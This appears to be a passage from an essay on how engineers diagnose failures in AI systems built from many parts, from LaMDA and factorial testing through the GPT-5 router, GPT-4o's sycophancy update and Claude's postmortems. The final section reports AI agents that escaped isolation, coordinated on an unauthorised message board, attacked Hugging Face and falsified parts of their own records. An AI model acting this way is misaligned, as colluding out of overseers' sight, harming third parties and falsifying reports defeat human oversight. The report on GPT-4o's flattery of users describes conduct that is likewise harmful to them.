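The shares also depend on what the company measures. The safety filter looks harmful here because the test counts good answers. If the test counted dangerous answers, the filter would probably look like the best part of the system. Even a reasonable-looking measure can mislead. Thoppilan and colleagues mention a trivial program that scores 70% for sensibleness by replying "I don't know" to every question and "Ok" to every statement.

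Small effects may also be noise. If each score came from 1,000 separately chosen questions, the bonus for combining retrieval and the ranker would have a standard error of about 3 points, so a bonus of 10 would be hard to attribute to chance. The calculation of the three-way interaction uses all eight scores, so its standard error would be over 4 points, and the company could conclude almost nothing from an estimate of −2.

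### How many tests it would take

Each component can be on or off, so adding one doubles the number of combinations. Testing k components in every combination takes 2ᵏ runs, so three components need 8 runs and ten need 1,024. At an hour per run, ten components would take about six weeks, but twenty would take 120 years.

Testing every combination of the documented LaMDA's parts would have been practical. It had five components (a search system, a calculator, a translator, a safety filter and a quality ranking), so a full factorial test, with each component switched on or off, would have needed 32 runs. People would have had to rate the replies from each run, but Google was already paying crowdworkers to do that. If Lemoine was right that LaMDA was connected to nearly all of Google's services, a full test would have been impossible, because thirty services have over a billion combinations.

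Engineers can do fewer runs by using a fractional design, which tests a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. For the invented chatbot, the company could do only four of the eight runs: retrieval alone, the safety filter alone, the ranker alone, and all three together. To estimate a component's effect, the company would take the average score of the two runs that include it and subtract the average of the two that don't.

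For retrieval, the four runs give (60 + 72) ÷ 2 − (48 + 55) ÷ 2 = 14.5 points, close to the 15 points from all eight. For the ranker, both give 9.5 points. But for the safety filter, the four runs give +2.5 points when all eight give −2, so the company would wrongly conclude that the filter was improving the answers.

The mistake occurs because, in the four chosen runs, the filter is on only when retrieval and the ranker are both on or both off. The test therefore can't distinguish the filter's effect from the bonus for combining the other two, and the bonus is counted as part of the filter's effect. Larger fractional designs reduce this problem. With ten components, 128 well-chosen runs can separate the effect of every component and every pair if interactions among three or more are too small to matter. Engineers have to use what they know about the system to guess whether that condition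 holds.

### Whether Google should have connected one system at a time

Lemoine complained to Wired that Google had connected its systems to LaMDA all at once, which was "not a controlled experiment". If so, he had a point, because a company that added all three components to the bare chatbot at once would see the score rise from 50% to 72% without learning that the safety filter was lowering it.

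Connecting one system at a time would have helped less than he implied. If the company adds retrieval before the ranker, retrieval seems to add 10 points and the ranker 15. If it adds the ranker first, the ranker seems to add 5 points and retrieval 20. Both experiments are properly controlled, since only one thing changes at each step, but a team that ran only one of them would get a misleading idea of which component mattered more.

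The same limit applies to Lemoine's tests for bias, such as the story about the bank loan. If LaMDA was fair to old men and to Chinese men but unfair to old Chinese men, changing one detail at a time would miss the bias.

Even after connecting everything at once, engineers can run a factorial test by switching components off in different combinations. They may lose the earlier version of the network, from before it learned to work with the new components, but Google could have avoided this by keeping copies of the old weights, as engineers commonly do. So even if Lemoine was right about how Google built LaMDA, the method he described was a poor way to learn about the system but didn't permanently prevent engineers from explaining it.

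Lemoine's own comparison between chatbots had the fault he complained about. In YES! Magazine, he credited a few extra components with the "spark of identity" that set LaMDA apart from Meena. But LaMDA also had a much bigger network, far more training text and fine-tuning on human ratings, so comparing the two couldn't show that the components had caused the spark, even if everyone agreed on how to measure it.

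Google's developers had less need than Lemoine to tell causes apart. Lemoine told Mind Matters that they used almost any method they could to fix problems like bias. If they changed the training data and the training goal together and the bias went down, they wouldn't know which change had worked. A team trying to get a product ready might not mind, but it would understand the product less well.

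### Finding the faulty step in a log

Researchers have since measured how hard it is to explain a failure when the log is complete. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, Who&When, from the failures of 127 systems in which several AI agents (language models that take actions as well as writing text) worked together on a task. People read the logs and marked the agent responsible and the step containing the decisive mistake, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success.

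The researchers then asked language models to find the same agent and step. They gave the models the whole log at once, showed it to them one step at a time, or had them repeatedly choose which half contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the exact step.

People had found an explanation for the failure in every log, so these numbers don't mean that the failures had none. But the people were also judging what would have happened if a step had gone differently, and they could have been wrong. The models in the study are old by now, and newer ones may well do better. LaMDA should have been an easier case, because it had one network and usually made no more than a handful of queries before replying.

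For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), experts read more than 150 logs and sorted the failures into 14 types, a list called MAST. Some failures come from poor instructions or design, some from agents failing to work together, and some from inadequate checking of the result. The experts agreed closely on which type a failure belonged to, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

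A shared list of failure types like this helps engineers count failures and decide what to fix first, but it doesn't explain them. One type is needlessly repeating a step. Someone skimming the log might mistake LaMDA's repeated query about Gascoigne for that failure, although the repeated query produced the search result that LaMDA used. To tell a pointless repetition from a useful one, an engineer has to know how the search system responds.

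### Looking inside the network

Logs can't show why the network generated a reference to the Jedi at all. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a method that can sometimes explain why a language model produces a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

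The researchers first train a substitute for part of the model. It does roughly the same calculations using "features", many of which correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or rhyming words. For a given input, they then map which features influenced which others in producing the next word. Because the substitute is imperfect, they check the map by strengthening or weakening features in the original model and seeing whether its output changes as expected.

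In one case, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The map showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model had identified the state as a step towards its answer. A similar map for LaMDA's reply might have shown whether features related to tension or humour led to the word "Jedi".

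But the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and most of the examples they published are successes. The method also doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. Anthropic said understanding the map for an input of a few dozen words took a few hours of work. ZDNet estimated that the conversation in Lemoine's document ran to about 5,000 words. Anyone wanting to do this for LaMDA in 2022 would also have had to invent the method first.

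Asking LaMDA why it wrote its reply about the Jedi would have been much quicker, but even a sensible answer would have been weak evidence of the reason. ZDNet criticised Lemoine for not asking LaMDA more about its own programming, although it added that LaMDA probably had no more information about itself than about anything else. One of Anthropic's experiments supports that doubt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A language model can learn how people explain addition separately from learning to add.

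## 2023 to 2026: AI products built from many parts, and failures their makers were slow to explain

By September 2023, fourteen months after dismissing Lemoine, Google offered a chatbot that could search Maps, YouTube and a user's Gmail. OpenAI and Anthropic also sold products built from several parts, and some of these products failed in ways that the companies took days or weeks to explain. Their reports on those failures describe how such systems work in far more detail than Google's replies to Lemoine did.

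### Bard and its connections

Google announced Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023. Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, called it an "experimental conversational AI service, powered by LaMDA". He explained that Bard used a lightweight version of LaMDA that needed less computing power, so Google could offer it to more people (SiliconANGLE, 2023). AI Business' *Google Unveils Bard* reported that Bard could answer questions about recent events, which ChatGPT could not do at the time. Bard still used LaMDA when Google opened it to the public in March, according to the company's post *Try Bard and share your feedback*.

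Google released the connections to other products on 19 September as Bard Extensions, which let Bard find information in Gmail, Docs, Drive, Maps, YouTube and Google's flight and hotel search. SiliconANGLE reported that Bard was by then running on a newer model, PaLM 2.

These connections show that joining a chatbot to Google's services was practical by late 2023. They don't prove that Lemoine was right about LaMDA, because Google released them more than a year after he left, for a different language model, and advertised them as "completely new".

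Bard also differed from the system Lemoine described to Marks, which nobody could stop without powering down all of Google. Users had to opt in to Bard's extensions and could switch Flights, Hotels, Maps and YouTube on and off individually. A single switch controlled Gmail, Docs and Drive. Google also promised never to use people's personal information to train Bard.

### Compound AI systems

In February 2024, Matei Zaharia, Omar Khattab and nine other researchers named this kind of design a "compound AI system" in an essay for Berkeley's AI research blog. AIhub republished the essay as *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems* (2024). It defines a compound AI system as one that handles a task using "multiple interacting components", such as several calls to a model, a program that retrieves documents, or an outside tool. It contrasts this with an AI model, which is "simply a statistical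 model".

The LaMDA of January 2022 easily fits the definition, but so would a language model with only a calculator attached. The definition covers a wide range of systems, most of them nothing like a chatbot joined to all of Google.

Zaharia and his colleagues saw more and more of the best AI results coming from compound systems, which excited them because it meant developers could get better results through clever engineering as well as by training bigger models. They also wrote that researchers had done far less work on developing and optimising compound systems than on training models. Engineers have to find out which parts of a system are helping in order to optimise it, so this was partly an admission that methods for understanding such systems were behind too.

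### GPT-5's router and Claude Code

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* calls it a "unified system", although it contained several models. A fast model answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model took the harder ones. A separate router chose between them, taking into account how complex the question was, whether it called for tools, and whether the user had written something like "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the two models took over, so the same question could go to any of four models.

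OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals from real use, such as when people switched models manually and which replies they preferred. This somewhat resembles Lemoine's claim that LaMDA's model changed while people were using it. But these signals changed the router, not the models that wrote the replies, and "continuously" might only mean a new version every week.

GPT-5's router broke on launch day. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Users saw weaker answers and couldn't tell whether the model was bad or the router had picked the wrong one. Altman also said OpenAI was adjusting how the router chose between models, so the outage may not have been the only problem. He promised to make it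 clearer which model was answering, according to a longer excerpt of his statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI.

This failure confused customers far more than it confused OpenAI, whose chief executive could explain it within about a day. Goldman (2025) suggested in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that routers might still be the future of AI.

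OpenAI said at launch that it planned to combine the models into one, but in September it began testing a second kind of routing. In a statement that Willison also reproduced, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT might switch models for messages on sensitive or emotional subjects. The switch was temporary, so someone who had chosen the older GPT-4o could get one reply from a different model and the next from GPT-4o. *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, in Gizmodo, reported that on 11 December OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free plan and its cheap Go plan to a reasoning model. A list of ChatGPT's parts that was accurate in August would have been wrong by Christmas. This makes it more plausible that Google's January 2022 paper was already out of date when Lemoine interviewed LaMDA that March.

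Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, is a well-documented example from 2026. A language model writes the code, but the software around it, known as a harness, strongly affects the result. The harness adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't type), sets how much the model reasons before it answers, and selects which parts of the session to send back to the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows that engineers can make Claude noticeably worse at programming by changing any of these, even if its weights stay the same.

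### A flattering update to GPT-4o

A company is more likely to publish a report on its own failure once it has found the cause, so these reports show what finding a cause involved but not how often failures stay unexplained.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

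The parts that interacted were elements of its training. OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each reply. One signal might measure whether a reply is correct and another whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

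An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.2 points higher. If OpenAI adds either new signal alone, the frank reply still wins by 0.1. If it adds both, together they add 0.4 points to the flattering reply's side, so that reply wins by 0.1 and training starts to make flattery more likely. An engineer who tested each new signal alone would see nothing wrong.

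OpenAI did test the combination. It usually tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into one model and evaluates that model before launch. The combined model did well on automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were good. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, and a test for it might well have caught the problem even if nobody knew which change was responsible.

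By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the update was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do both without knowing what had gone wrong. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published the account of several changes acting together. Willison called the first explanation "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

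Even OpenAI's second explanation is tentative. OpenAI could see from logs of conversations that GPT-4o flattered people, but not which change had caused it, because training had combined the effects of all the changes in one set of weights. Testing every combination of the three changes OpenAI named would have meant training eight versions of the model. This would have been expensive but possible, so the cause could have been found. OpenAI's report includes no such experiment, and how much each change contributed remains unclear.

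### Three faults at once in Claude

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude began getting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run its models.

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Anthropic's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fix from 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
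| Corrupted output | 25 August | The software gave high probabilities to unsuitable tokens, such as Thai characters in an English reply | Removed the faulty setting on 2 September |
| Compiler | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | The software sometimes failed to consider the most probable next token | Removed the change from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September |

The routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which accidentally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first message, so some people had a run of poor replies while others noticed nothing.

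Engineers found the compiler fault while trying to repair a different problem. In December 2024, they had noticed that when they set Claude to always choose the most probable token, the software occasionally dropped that token. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, had converted some steps to 32 bits to make them run faster. A 32-bit number holds more digits, so two steps could rank different tokens as the most probable, and the software could drop the right one. The engineers added a workaround.

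In August 2025, the engineers rewrote this code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes. The bug could also appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether the engineers had debugging tools on. This is much like the entanglement that Sculley's team at Google had described ten years earlier.

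Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks and safety tests, and releases them to a small group first. Its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that had gone wrong but that users hadn't reported. The symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

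Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and announced on 12 September, in its public incident log *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. The diagnosis had taken about two weeks, and by then the first fault was more than five weeks old.

Engineers were able to explain most of these faults once they had enough reports and time. They reproduced the shortcut's bug in a short piece of code, which they sent to the shortcut's developers. Anthropic thinks the bug may also have affected some replies from Sonnet 4, but it couldn't reproduce the bug there despite a long investigation. It removed the change from that model as a precaution.

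Finding these faults did not require interpreting a neural network's weights, because the faults were in the software that ran the network. The same methods would not have explained why LaMDA's network produced its reply about the Jedi.

### Three changes to Claude Code

About six months later, Anthropic was investigating another wave of complaints. This time it blamed three changes to the software around its models, mainly in Claude Code:

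- On 4 March 2026, it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen.
- On 26 March, it began deleting Claude's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so that they would resume faster.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100.

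Willison (2026) concluded that the models themselves were not to blame. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March and had dealt with all three changes by 20 April, nearly seven weeks later. That interval overstates how long the diagnosis took, because engineers made the last two changes after the investigation had started.

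The first change was easy to trace because Anthropic had explained it to users in the product. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less waiting. Users said they preferred to wait longer for better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

The second problem took over a week to diagnose. Anthropic had meant to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made the software delete it again at every turn for the rest of the session. If a programmer left for an hour and a half while Claude was halfway through reorganising her code, Claude could carry on when she returned, but with each new message it would lose more of its reasons for the earlier edits. It might then repeat work or choose an odd tool. The deletions also kept Anthropic's servers from reusing text they had already processed. Anthropic believes this led to a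 seemingly unrelated complaint, that some people were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

This bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of past messages, the interface through which it sends requests to the model, and the model's extended reasoning. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Most of these checks didn't include a session that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder for staff to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions.

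Afterwards, Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty code changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Newer models may shorten this kind of search, though the engineers had a harder task because they first had to work out which changes to suspect.

The new line in the system prompt had shown no problems in several weeks of internal testing. To find the problem, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure their effect, using a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line immediately. Anthropic says the line did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, but the 3% figure alone doesn't show how much of the harm came from the combination, or why shorter text led to worse code. Anthropic had already noticed that Opus 4.7 works better on hard problems when it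 writes more, which is a likely reason the code got worse.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of its live systems. In 2026, its tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. Anthropic could immediately confirm that the systems running the models were unaffected, which narrowed the search to the software around them. The company gave much of the credit to users who sent specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

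### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another during security tests exchanged messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports these figures; it was written for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day, according to its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One of its teams had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the people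 who led the response to an earlier security problem in July didn't know about the board. Wijk and colleagues had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which let them reconstruct the main events and many of the agents' stated reasons for joining in. But the records lacked exact times for individual actions, most were missing some activity, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI had also erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the affected software. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for some time. The attack could therefore largely be explained once people had the records and enough time, but some details may be lost for good, and the investigators still don't know why so many agents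 stopped at once on 12 July.
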